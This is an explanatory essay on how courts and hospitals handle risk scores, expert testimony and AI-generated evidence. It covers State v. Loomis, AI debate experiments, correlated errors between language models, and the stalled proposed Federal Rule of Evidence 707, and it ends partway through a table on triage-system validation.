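By the 2010s many American courts were using computerized actuarial tools to calculate risk. One of them was Northpointe's COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of pretrial misconduct, any new crime, and a new violent crime. Each score ranks the person against a comparison group, so an 8 doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending.

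Eric Loomis scored high on all three risk scores. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

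Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, for three reasons. He couldn't check its accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret. It was based on what other people had done. It also used his gender, although neither side could establish exactly how.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all the participating justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's challenge to the use of a risk score in his sentencing. They reasoned that he could at least check the 21 answers about his criminal record listed in the report, and could argue that the resulting score was wrong. They considered the sentence individualized because the score was only one factor in it. They also reasoned that accounting for gender made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women.

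But the court limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determining factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report to a judge that contains a COMPAS score must list these limits, along with five cautions:

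- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores are based on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
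- The program was designed to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The judge who sentenced Loomis had not seen the five cautions, but the justices upheld the sentence because he said he would have imposed the same one without the score.

### What the cautions left out

None of the cautions includes an error rate. An unsigned 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* objected that judges would learn of criticisms without learning how strong they were, and that most judges couldn't work this out themselves. Cen and colleagues add that the court recognized several risks but didn't give defendants the access they would need to test whether those risks affected their own scores.

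The state cited studies that put COMPAS's predictive validity between 0.50 and 0.73. These are AUROC values, which here measure how well the scores rank people by risk, and 0.50 is no better than guessing. Even the justices may have found such figures confusing. Justice Abrahamson, who wrote separately, cited a New York study as finding "71% accuracy." That was probably an AUROC of 0.71, which doesn't mean that 71 percent of the predictions came true. She complained that the court had not understood COMPAS and had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe explaining it.

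The caution about minority offenders could have been much more informative. Two months before the ruling, the news organization ProPublica had published its analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, which the court mentioned without its numbers. It checked whether defendants had a new offense on record within two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
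| Of those who reoffended, share scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the first two rows, which show that the score's mistakes harmed Black defendants more. Northpointe emphasized the last row, which shows that a given risk category means roughly the same for both groups. Both sets of figures are correct. When one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both groups usually produces different rates of false alarms.

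A judge who has a defendant's score needs the last row to interpret it. Across all the Broward defendants, about 61 percent of those scored medium or high reoffended, compared with 31 percent of those scored low. A judge who knew this would see that the score was informative, but also that nearly four in ten of those scored medium or high had no new offense on record.

The caution about group data is weaker than it looks, because every prediction about a person, including a judge's hunch or a doctor's prognosis, depends on what happened to similar people. If 61 percent of a group reoffends and the judge knows nothing else relevant about a member of it, 61 percent is the best estimate for that member. The judge should therefore consider whether they have other relevant information about that person.

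The court responded to worries about error by saying that the score could never decide the case. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Requiring judges to give independent reasons does give appeals courts something to review, and it prevents a sentence that rests on the score alone. But a score can change the outcome of a close case without being the only reason for it. The size of its error matters if this sometimes happens, and there is no point in showing judges the score if it never does.

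The limits are also hard to apply together. Judges may use the score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison but not to determine whether someone goes to prison, and for a borderline offender those are the same decision.

### What judges do with the scores

Field studies differ on how much risk scores influence judges. In a study reported in 2018, the economist Bo Cowgill compared Broward County defendants whose COMPAS scores fell just above or just below the cutoff between two risk categories. The two groups were otherwise very similar, but defendants just above the cutoff spent roughly one to four weeks longer in jail before trial. A one-point difference should not matter that much, so the judges were probably reacting to the category's name.

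In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases there and found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also rose. Kentucky's system also recommended release without cash bail for some defendants. Alex Albright, another economist, estimated that this recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright attributes the increase to the protection from blame that the recommendation gave judges if a released defendant committed a crime.

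Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that scores also affected felony sentences in Virginia. Defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants. Youth is among the best predictors of reoffending, but judges also regard young people as less blameworthy. They were overriding the score because they had another goal, not because they misunderstood it.

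The best-designed study, in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether the judge at a defendant's first hearing saw a score from a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analyzed 1,891 cases and found no significant overall effect on the judges' decisions. A later analysis found that the tool did not make the decisions more accurate, and that automatically following its recommendations would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

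None of these researchers varied the warnings, so the studies can't show whether Wisconsin's cautions change any sentences. They suggest, though, that a category or a default recommendation can influence judges more than a bare score. Ignoring a nine-factor formula also does little harm if the formula predicts no better than the judge, but ignoring a better predictor would do much more. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City data that a machine-learning model could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that such estimates are too high because they count every departure from the prediction as a mistake.

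### "This is not medical advice"

Chatbots used to attach a warning to many medical answers, typically that the system was not a doctor and the user should see one. Sonali Sharma and colleagues tested successive models with 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers to the questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26 percent in 2022 to less than 1 percent in 2025. For the images, it fell from about 20 percent in 2023 to about 1 percent in 2025. The latest models in the study are well behind today's, so current rates may differ.

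Sharma's team counted only disclaimers within the answers, which excludes notices such as the line ChatGPT has long displayed near the chat box reminding users that it can make mistakes. The researchers considered the decline in disclaimers a safety problem. That concern is reasonable for new users, who may not know that a fluent answer can be wrong. But the models were also improving, and on mammograms the more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers.

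A disclaimer on every answer is as likely to appear on a correct answer as on a wrong one, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The same is true of Wisconsin's cautions, which accompany every COMPAS score whether or not the person goes on to reoffend. Such warnings can lower readers' trust in general, but they can't help readers tell which answers or scores are more likely to be wrong.

An experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues, published in 2025, fits this reasoning. Four hundred participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities from pictures, then saw a language model's advice and could change their answers. Some also saw a disclaimer, while others saw other aids meant to prevent blind trust. The aids led people to accept less of the wrong advice but also to reject more of the good advice, so they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. A frightened patient making a medical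 decision might take a warning more seriously than someone solving a puzzle, or might ignore it.

If patients do heed the disclaimer, it may harm them. Someone whose chatbot correctly identifies an emergency should not hesitate to get help because of a note that the answer isn't medical advice.

### A warning about this patient

A more useful warning would give an error rate for people like the patient concerned. Suppose an AI advisory system in an emergency department reads wrist X-rays and reports either a fracture or no fracture. The hospital has tested it on 1,000 patients under 60 and 1,000 patients over 75 with thin bones, confirming each result with a more detailed scan. These figures are invented:

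| | Under 60 | Over 75, thin bones |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fracture | 200 | 400 |
| Fractures the system missed | 6 | 60 |
| All "no fracture" results | 766 | 630 |
| Share of "no fracture" results that were wrong | 0.8% | 9.5% |

An average error rate is only slightly more useful than a general warning that the system sometimes misses fractures. Across both groups, about 4.7 percent of the "no fracture" results were wrong, which is far above the rate for younger patients and far below the rate for older ones. With separate rates, the doctor can send a 30-year-old home and order another scan for an 80-year-old.

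The hospital has to choose the right error rate, as the Broward figures show. The system missed 15 percent of the fractures in the older group, but a doctor with a "no fracture" result needs to know how often such results are wrong, which is 9.5 percent of the time. For a "fracture" result, the doctor would need to know what share of those results are false alarms.

The warning should also give the doctors' own error rate. If doctors reading the same X-rays without help wrongly report "no fracture" in 14 percent of the older patients they clear, they should respond to the system's 9.5 percent by ordering the extra scan rather than by going back to unaided judgment. Blackmun made a similar comparison when he asked whether psychiatrists predicted violence any better than an ordinary person who had the statistics.

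Narrower groups make the rate more relevant but leave fewer cases to calculate it from. The hospital might have only 30 earlier "no fracture" results for women over 75 who take steroids. Even if all 30 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 10 percent. The system could report "no misses in 30 similar patients" alongside the 9.5 percent rate for the larger group, so that the doctor doesn't conclude that it never misses a fracture in these patients.

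## Experts questioned together in Australian and English courts

A doctor can learn from an error rate how often a system is wrong, but not what a second expert would think of the patient. Judges can have a similar problem in ordinary trials, where rival experts may testify weeks apart and answer only the lawyers' questions. Australian courts developed a procedure called concurrent evidence, or the "hot tub," in which the experts first identify where they disagree and then testify together.

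### How it works

The Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016) describes the usual steps:

1. Each side's expert writes a separate report.
2. The experts meet without the lawyers, who must not encourage them to avoid agreement.
3. They write a joint report listing where they agree, partly agree and disagree, with a short reason for each difference.
4. At the hearing they take the oath together and sit side by side. Each may explain in their own words what the main disagreements are.
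5. The judge leads them through the issues one at a time. The judge, the lawyers and the other experts can all ask questions, and the lawyers can still cross-examine.
6. At the end, the experts may summarize their views, including any that have changed.

Many disagreements between experts turn out to be about assumptions or terminology rather than expertise. In Oxera's *Using the 'hot tub'*, the Australian judge Steven Rares recalls experts who differed only because each side's lawyers had given them different assumptions. Nobody had asked either expert whether they would accept the other's conclusion under the other's assumptions. In a 2015 English case about life-sustaining treatment for a woman with advanced multiple sclerosis, three medical experts testified together, and the judge found that much of their disagreement was over terminology.

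*Merton and the Hot Tub* (Edmond, 2009) traces the practice of questioning experts together to Australian experiments in the 1970s. Judges there worried that experts were taking the side of whoever paid them. The Federal Court formally provided for the procedure in 1998, and according to Mondaq's *Guide to concurrent evidence in New South Wales*, it is now the norm in that state's civil trials. England piloted the procedure in Manchester from 2010 and adopted a rule for it in April 2013. English experts already had to meet and write joint statements, so the main change was questioning them together.

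### What the evaluations could show

The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016) surveyed judges, lawyers and experts. Only six judges rated the results. All six thought questioning experts together saved hearing time and helped them settle disputed points, and five thought it improved the evidence. Among lawyers, 84 percent thought it improved the evidence, but only 56 percent thought it saved time. Among experts, the figures were 60 and 73 percent.

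Some of the reported time savings were large. One family judge took four hours to hear expert evidence that might have filled two days. But judges have to prepare much more thoroughly, and only two of the six judges thought the parties saved money.

None of these figures measures accuracy. A judge can find the experts' discussion clear and helpful and still believe the wrong expert. Edmond, Ferguson and Ward (2018), in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence*, call the evidence that the procedure works "largely anecdotal and impressionistic." They add that much of it comes from specialist courts and tribunals, where the factfinder may already know something about the field. A better test would randomly assign judges to hear the experts together or separately in simulated cases with known answers.

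### Dominant experts and doubtful agreement

One expert told the Civil Justice Council that joint questioning was almost a case of "who dominates wins." Another had become more vocal as the opposing expert became quieter. Under the Australian guidelines, the judge is meant to prevent one expert from dominating, but a judge who doesn't know the subject may mistake assertiveness for knowledge. A barrister with experience of the procedure replied that an expert who is outclassed in a joint session would probably do badly under cross-examination too.

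Agreement can also be misleading. Edmond points out that experts who meet in private may compromise to protect their profession or avoid cross-examination, and that what they settled is then difficult to reopen. Two experts with the same training may agree because both learned the same mistake. If two hair examiners had met in 1985, they might well have signed a joint statement that exaggerated what a microscope could show.

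Juries rarely see the procedure. Most of Australia had effectively abolished civil juries by the late 1980s, and English judges decide nearly all civil cases alone. A senior New South Wales judge suggested in 2001 that experts in criminal cases could meet before trial. Edmond objects that the state usually has more experts and that the defense might have to reveal weaknesses in the prosecution's case early enough for the prosecution to fix them. Opposing experts reduced guilty votes in the firearms experiments, but because juries rarely see experts questioned together, it is unclear how jurors would respond to that format.

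### Neutral experts and Cheng's consensus rule

A court can also appoint its own expert, though American federal judges rarely do. In 1996, a judge in the silicone breast implant litigation appointed four scientists, who reported two years later that they had found no good evidence that implants caused the diseases at issue. A court-appointed expert has no client to please but, as Edmond notes, still has professional commitments. If the court hears only that expert, it may never learn that other specialists disagree.

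Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, proposes a more radical change. He argues that judges and jurors lack the knowledge to answer scientific questions, so they should decide what the relevant experts believe, such as whether those experts think a drug causes birth defects. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024) explain in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* that this would end *Daubert* hearings and require verdicts to follow the consensus. The old *Frye* test also relied on general acceptance, but only to decide what jurors could hear. Evans, a social scientist at Cardiff University, would keep a hearing at which the judge uses the consensus to decide who may testify and how much weight their testimony deserves.

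Cheng is right that laypeople can more easily find out what experts in a field believe than whether those experts are correct, but choosing the field is difficult. Most firearms examiners believe they can trace a bullet to one gun, while many statisticians and research scientists doubt that anyone has shown this. A judge who chooses between these groups has largely decided the question. Consensus also can't settle disputes about one person, such as what killed a particular baby, because experts in a field have no collective view on individual cases.

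### Debates between AI systems

Two or more AI systems could follow a similar procedure, answering separately, comparing their reasons, and giving the decision-maker a joint list of disagreements. Researchers have mostly tested a more adversarial version called debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge.

The newest large experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Another group questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the sessions. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

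The improvement is less impressive than it looks because guessing would have scored 50 percent and the researchers had deliberately recruited many people with false beliefs about the topics. The debate group also started about ten points lower, and chance could explain the nine-point gap at the end because each group had fewer than 100 people. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave the best result, 65.3 percent, and group discussion after the debate did not improve the results.

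Weaker models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but cut that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they agreed. Forcing agreement lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Accuracy fell from 93 to 82 percent even when the researchers had given two of the three copies the correct background belief.

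Experts questioned together in a "hot tub" give their own opinions instead of defending an assigned side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a setup closer to this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge was scored on how well it recognized right and wrong answers, with equal weight on each. Compared with hearing only the first model defend its answer, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

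The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the pairings where the critic failed to help, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Further rounds of argument gave no benefit beyond that of the critic's opening statement. A computer could check the answers to these problems, so the results may not apply to choosing a treatment.

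Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer difficult reading questions. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported much better results in 2024, when human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent without help. But their debaters could quote from a story the judges couldn't see. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues let judges see everything the debaters saw, the judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

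### Why different systems make the same mistakes

A second system is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives several reasons why the two may make the same mistakes. Developers train on overlapping collections of public text, sometimes build on the same base model, and measure progress with the same tests.

Suppose two systems each answer 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. (Meadow wrongly assumed this kind of independence in Sally Clark's trial.) With a correlation of *r* between their errors, the figure is 0.01 + (*r* × 0.09):

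| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |

The middle row uses the average correlation of 0.21 that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* among ten models judging other models' work. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. At 0.21, agreement between two systems is still reassuring, because it cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 3.4 percent, but much less so than the independent figure suggests.

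The overlap is stronger on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

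The Colombian results also show why a list of disagreements may be better than a vote. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. A lawyer reading a list of disagreements might recognize a correct minority answer that a vote would have discarded.

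A second system from another company may make the same mistakes as the first. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared just as many errors. Across six setups, replacing the original judge with a checking stage improved accuracy by 10 points where their errors overlapped least and by 3 where they overlapped most. A hospital should therefore measure how much the two systems' errors overlap on its own solved cases.

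It should also show the doctor each system's accuracy record. If one system is right 95 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, the more accurate one is right in at least 83 percent of their disagreements on yes-or-no questions, unless their errors tend to occur on different questions. A doctor who sees only that they disagree may assume each is equally likely to be right and reject good advice.

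### A joint statement on appendicitis

Suppose a 35-year-old man has appendicitis, and a hospital asks two AI systems whether he should have surgery or try antibiotics first. Each answers before seeing the other's work. They then exchange reasons once and write a joint statement, without being told to agree. The hospital keeps the original answers so the doctor can see whether either system changed its answer and why.

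The patient is invented, but the rates of later surgery come from two real trials:

| Question | System A | System B | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the diagnosis? | Appendicitis, with no rupture or abscess | Same | Agreed, but both relied on the same scan report |
| Are antibiotics a reasonable first treatment? | Only if no stone is blocking the appendix | Yes | B assumed there was no stone because the scan report didn't mention one |
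| How likely is surgery later if he takes antibiotics? | About 49% within four years | About 39% within five years | A used an American trial that included patients with stones; B used a Finnish trial that excluded them |
| What should he do? | Have surgery now | Try antibiotics | A gave priority to preventing a relapse during his six months at sea; B gave priority to avoiding an operation |

Experts in English courts must already summarize the range of opinion, but here each difference also comes with a reason the doctor can act on. The doctor asks a radiologist to check the scan again for a stone. If there is no stone, A should accept antibiotics as reasonable and move its estimate closer to B's. The remaining disagreement is about what matters most to the patient, so the doctor should ask him how he feels about surgery and about falling ill far from a hospital.

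The radiologist should also check the diagnosis against the original images, even though both systems gave the same one. Both relied on the scan report, so if it was wrong, the error affected both diagnoses.

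## Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 on AI opinions

When an American judge screens an expert's opinion under Rule 702, the judge also screens any AI system the expert relied on. But a party might have a police officer, instead of an expert, tell the jury what an AI system concluded. Because the officer offers no expert opinion, the system's conclusion may reach jurors before anyone has shown that it is reliable. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been studying this gap since 2023 and has drafted a new Rule 707 to close it.

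### How an AI opinion can avoid screening

Suppose a facial recognition program reports that the man in a security video is the defendant. The party offering the printout must authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. The standard is low, and a written certificate can replace a witness. The certificate can establish that the printout came from the program, but not how often the program identifies the wrong person.

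The rule against hearsay doesn't clearly help either. It generally stops witnesses from repeating another person's out-of-court statement to prove that it was true, and a program is not a person. Furman's committee worried about the witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Cross-examining that witness would reveal very little.

### What questioning exposed when an expert was there

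Screening has worked fairly well when an expert brings the AI output to court. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected several examples in the agenda book for its May meeting. In one, *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over the management of a trust, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of damages. He could not recall what he had typed into it, say what sources it had used, or explain how it worked. The judge put the same question to Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time. When asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, Copilot replied that experts should verify them first. The judge did not trust the expert's figures.

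A system that gives varying answers isn't necessarily unreliable, because the differences may be trivial and someone can measure how often the answers are right. The bigger problem was that the expert's question was missing, so nobody could repeat the check. Today's models are much better at arithmetic than the Copilot of 2024, but if an expert keeps no record of the question, others still can't repeat the check.

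In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a Delaware patent case, the judge excluded the testimony of a damages expert who had used two commercial tools to compare the value of patents. The expert couldn't explain how one tool calculated its scores. He understood the other, IPlytics, but gave equal weight to all its factors, including the number of inventors listed on the patent, without connecting them to what a patent is worth. He had to show that the tool's output answered the question in the case, as well as understand how the tool worked.

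The judge in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025) was more lenient, and reasonably so. An engineer had concluded that a splitting maul, a tool for chopping logs, was defective. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT, which confirmed his view. The judge saw "little risk" that this had affected the engineer's opinion, which was based on decades of experience and his own analysis. But ChatGPT's agreement added little support unless the engineer would also have disclosed it if ChatGPT had disagreed.

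### What the two drafts would require

The first draft appeared in August 2025 in the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025). It was only two sentences long. The evidence committee rewrote it in May 2026 after reading the public's comments:

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" that would be expert testimony if it came from a witness | The same, but only for a product of artificial intelligence |
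| Reliability | Refers to Rule 702's four requirements | Writes the four requirements into the rule |
| Expert | Not mentioned as a condition | Ordinarily needed to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence |
| Notice | None in the text | Reasonable notice to the other side |
| Exception | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a judge can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them |
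| Definition | None | Taken from a 2020 federal law on AI |

The four requirements are still helpfulness, sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application, and the party offering the evidence has to establish all four.

The committee changed "machine-generated" because many readers thought the term would cover emails and spreadsheets. The new definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This still seems broad enough to include the risk scores and DNA software described earlier. Including them is sensible because an older formula can mislead a jury as easily as a neural network can.

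The new expert requirement is a strong presumption, so a judge may accept other proof of reliability only "in exceptional circumstances," such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The notice requirement gives the opposing party time to examine the system and hire its own expert.

One remaining weakness is that the expert can persuade the judge before trial and then stay away, so jurors may receive the AI's conclusion with nobody to cross-examine. The committee suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Its earlier version warned them not to assume the evidence was reliable "or unreliable," and dropping those two words was a mistake, because jurors can also go wrong by dismissing a well-tested system.

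### Objections from almost every side

According to the committee's agenda book, three of the 59 comments on the first draft supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The rule met its most extensive opposition yet at the January 29 hearing, though Overley (2026), in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, thought the criticism was constructive.

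Some critics thought the rule came too early. The Justice Department saw only "a handful of anecdotal cases," and the association of federal magistrate judges wanted to wait and see what problems arose. One witness had found no case in which a party offered the conclusions of generative AI without an expert (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026, January 15 hearing packet).

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association answered that courts need a rule now. According to the ACLU, prosecutors often call officers who don't know how an investigative tool works and say only that they used it as they were trained to. Both sides may be right about the facts, because police tools such as facial recognition are mostly not generative AI. The Justice Department also has a stake in the outcome, since its own prosecutors would have to meet the new requirements.

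The best-known harm from such tools happens before trial, where Rule 707 would not apply. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued the St. Louis police after they arrested and jailed him largely because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The database consisted mostly of people of color who had received traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in the software. A judge let his claim go ahead. An evidence rule would have protected him only if prosecutors had taken the match to trial.

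Other critics thought the rule too broad. Plaintiffs' lawyers worried that it would apply to dashcam videos, fetal heart monitors and truckers' electronic logs, which courts now admit routinely. Capra, the committee's reporter, replied that the rule covers only conclusions that would require an expert if a person stated them, and a dashcam just records what happens. The New York City Bar suggested making this explicit by limiting the rule to machines that draw inferences rather than measure. That would help in most cases, but a single device may do both. A fetal monitor is measuring when it displays a baby's heart rate and drawing an inference when it warns of distress.

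*Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (LexVisio, 2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing expert rules already handle sophisticated computer analysis. Those rules do handle it when there is an expert, but a party that offers the analysis without one may have to meet only the authentication standard, which is lower and mainly concerns where the evidence came from.

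Several groups had the opposite worry, that a rule about AI evidence without an expert would encourage lawyers to offer it. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) makes this argument, as did Lawyers for Civil Justice, which opposed the first draft as too permissive. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who first suggested the rule, wrote that "the status quo already allows this," as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the law, but the first draft might have given the idea to a lawyer who had never thought of doing without an expert. The presumption in the redraft largely removes that risk.

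The Justice Department raised a practical problem that the redraft doesn't solve. A doctor may use an AI system well without being able to prove that it is reliable, so a party might need one expert on the patient and another on the software, which would be hardest on parties with little money. Rule 702 may already require this when the doctor testifies, though, and one judge's thorough examination of a tool could make later cases cheaper. The Department also worried about later cases relying on an earlier ruling, because parties might choose a weak case to seek a ruling on a widely used tool.

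### Explaining a system or testing it

Nobody can fully trace how a large neural network reaches a particular answer, so the law professors Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito would exclude evidence generated by one. They give the example of a program that seemed to have learned to recognize horses in photographs but relied on a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures.

Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept good test results in place of an explanation. They borrow a question from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who asked whether a person would rather trust an aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 flights without such an explanation. Most people would choose the second, but they should still be nervous, because 100 safe flights are compatible with a crash rate as high as 3 percent.

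The committee took a middle position in its draft note. A judge should usually exclude output from a process nobody can explain, but the party offering it can overcome this presumption by having an expert describe the system's training and by showing a low error rate in validation studies.

Testing deserves more weight than the note gives it. Human experts often can't explain their judgments either, like the firearms examiner who couldn't state his threshold for an identification. Courts learned far more from studies of examiners' errors than from examiners' explanations. The horse program shows why tests need to be better, since it would have passed a test on photographs from the same collection but failed on pictures without the tag. Explanations are most useful for suggesting which new conditions to test.

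### From the May decision to a stalled rule

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish its redraft of Rule 707 for comment and to consult technology experts in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In June the committee overseeing all the federal rules approved proposed changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 for public comment, according to an announcement by the District Court for the Northern Mariana Islands. Rule 707 was not among the rules approved for comment.

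According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the October symposium was to consider whether Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on deepfakes were necessary. The committee met in Boston on October 15. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the meeting opened with a deepfakes panel that included OpenAI and Meta staff. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the rulemaking as stalled and officials as moving closer to shelving it.

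A rule takes three years to adopt, so if the committee waits, a problem that becomes common in 2027 would go without a remedy until about 2030. For deepfakes, the committee intends to finish a draft rule and keep it ready in case the need becomes clear. The same approach would suit Rule 707.

### Treating an AI's statement as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different way to close the gap. In the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. If ChatGPT were a person, the hearsay rule would normally exclude that testimony. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which of those statements to admit.

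His proposal has the advantage of being simple. A judge could exclude the officer's account of ChatGPT's opinion without holding a hearing on how ChatGPT works, and a party that wanted the evidence admitted would have good reason to call an expert.

The committee thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and a program can't be cross-examined. The rule's exceptions could also admit unreliable evidence. For example, courts often accept records that a business keeps routinely, including a hospital's diagnoses. If a hospital's software adds a diagnosis to every patient's file, the record may count as routine even if the software has never been tested. Judges would need to ask about error rates anyway, and under Rule 707 they would do so directly.

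Jonathan, Benjamin and Timothy Redgrave proposed a stricter alternative in their comment to the committee. Under their proposal, AI output could never serve as expert testimony, but human experts could rely on it if they showed that it was reliable for the task. This would guarantee that opposing counsel had someone to cross-examine. It would also require a party to pay for a witness even when independent tests had shown that a system makes fewer mistakes than the available experts.

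### Checking a hospital's triage adviser

A hospital can apply the four requirements to an AI advisory system before using it with patients. Suppose the system reads the symptoms, medical history and vital signs of people arriving at the emergency department and recommends how urgently a doctor should see each one, and a nurse makes the decision.

The hospital should first ask whether the system would help. Even an accurate system adds nothing if it catches only the cases that nurses already catch, so the hospital needs the nurses' error rates as well as the system's.

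Whether the system has sufficient data depends on its training and on what it receives about each patient. In its note, the committee tells judges to check that the training data represent the population in the case. A triage system can also learn to rely on a misleading cue, as the horse program did with the copyright tag. If its training records included blood tests, it may have learned to associate a doctor's order for a particular test with serious illness, but that cue is missing at the front desk, where no doctor has ordered tests yet.

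Both a method and its application need to be validated, and the developer's own results may not hold in a new setting. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its developer had reported AUROC values of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In Michigan the value was 0.63, and the program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

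The hospital can avoid such a surprise by running the triage system in the background for a few months without showing nurses its advice. Doctors who don't know what either the system or the nurse recommended then judge from each patient's outcome how urgent the case really was. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Setting | Urgent patients missed by system | Urgent patients missed by nurses | False alarms by system | False alarms by nurses |
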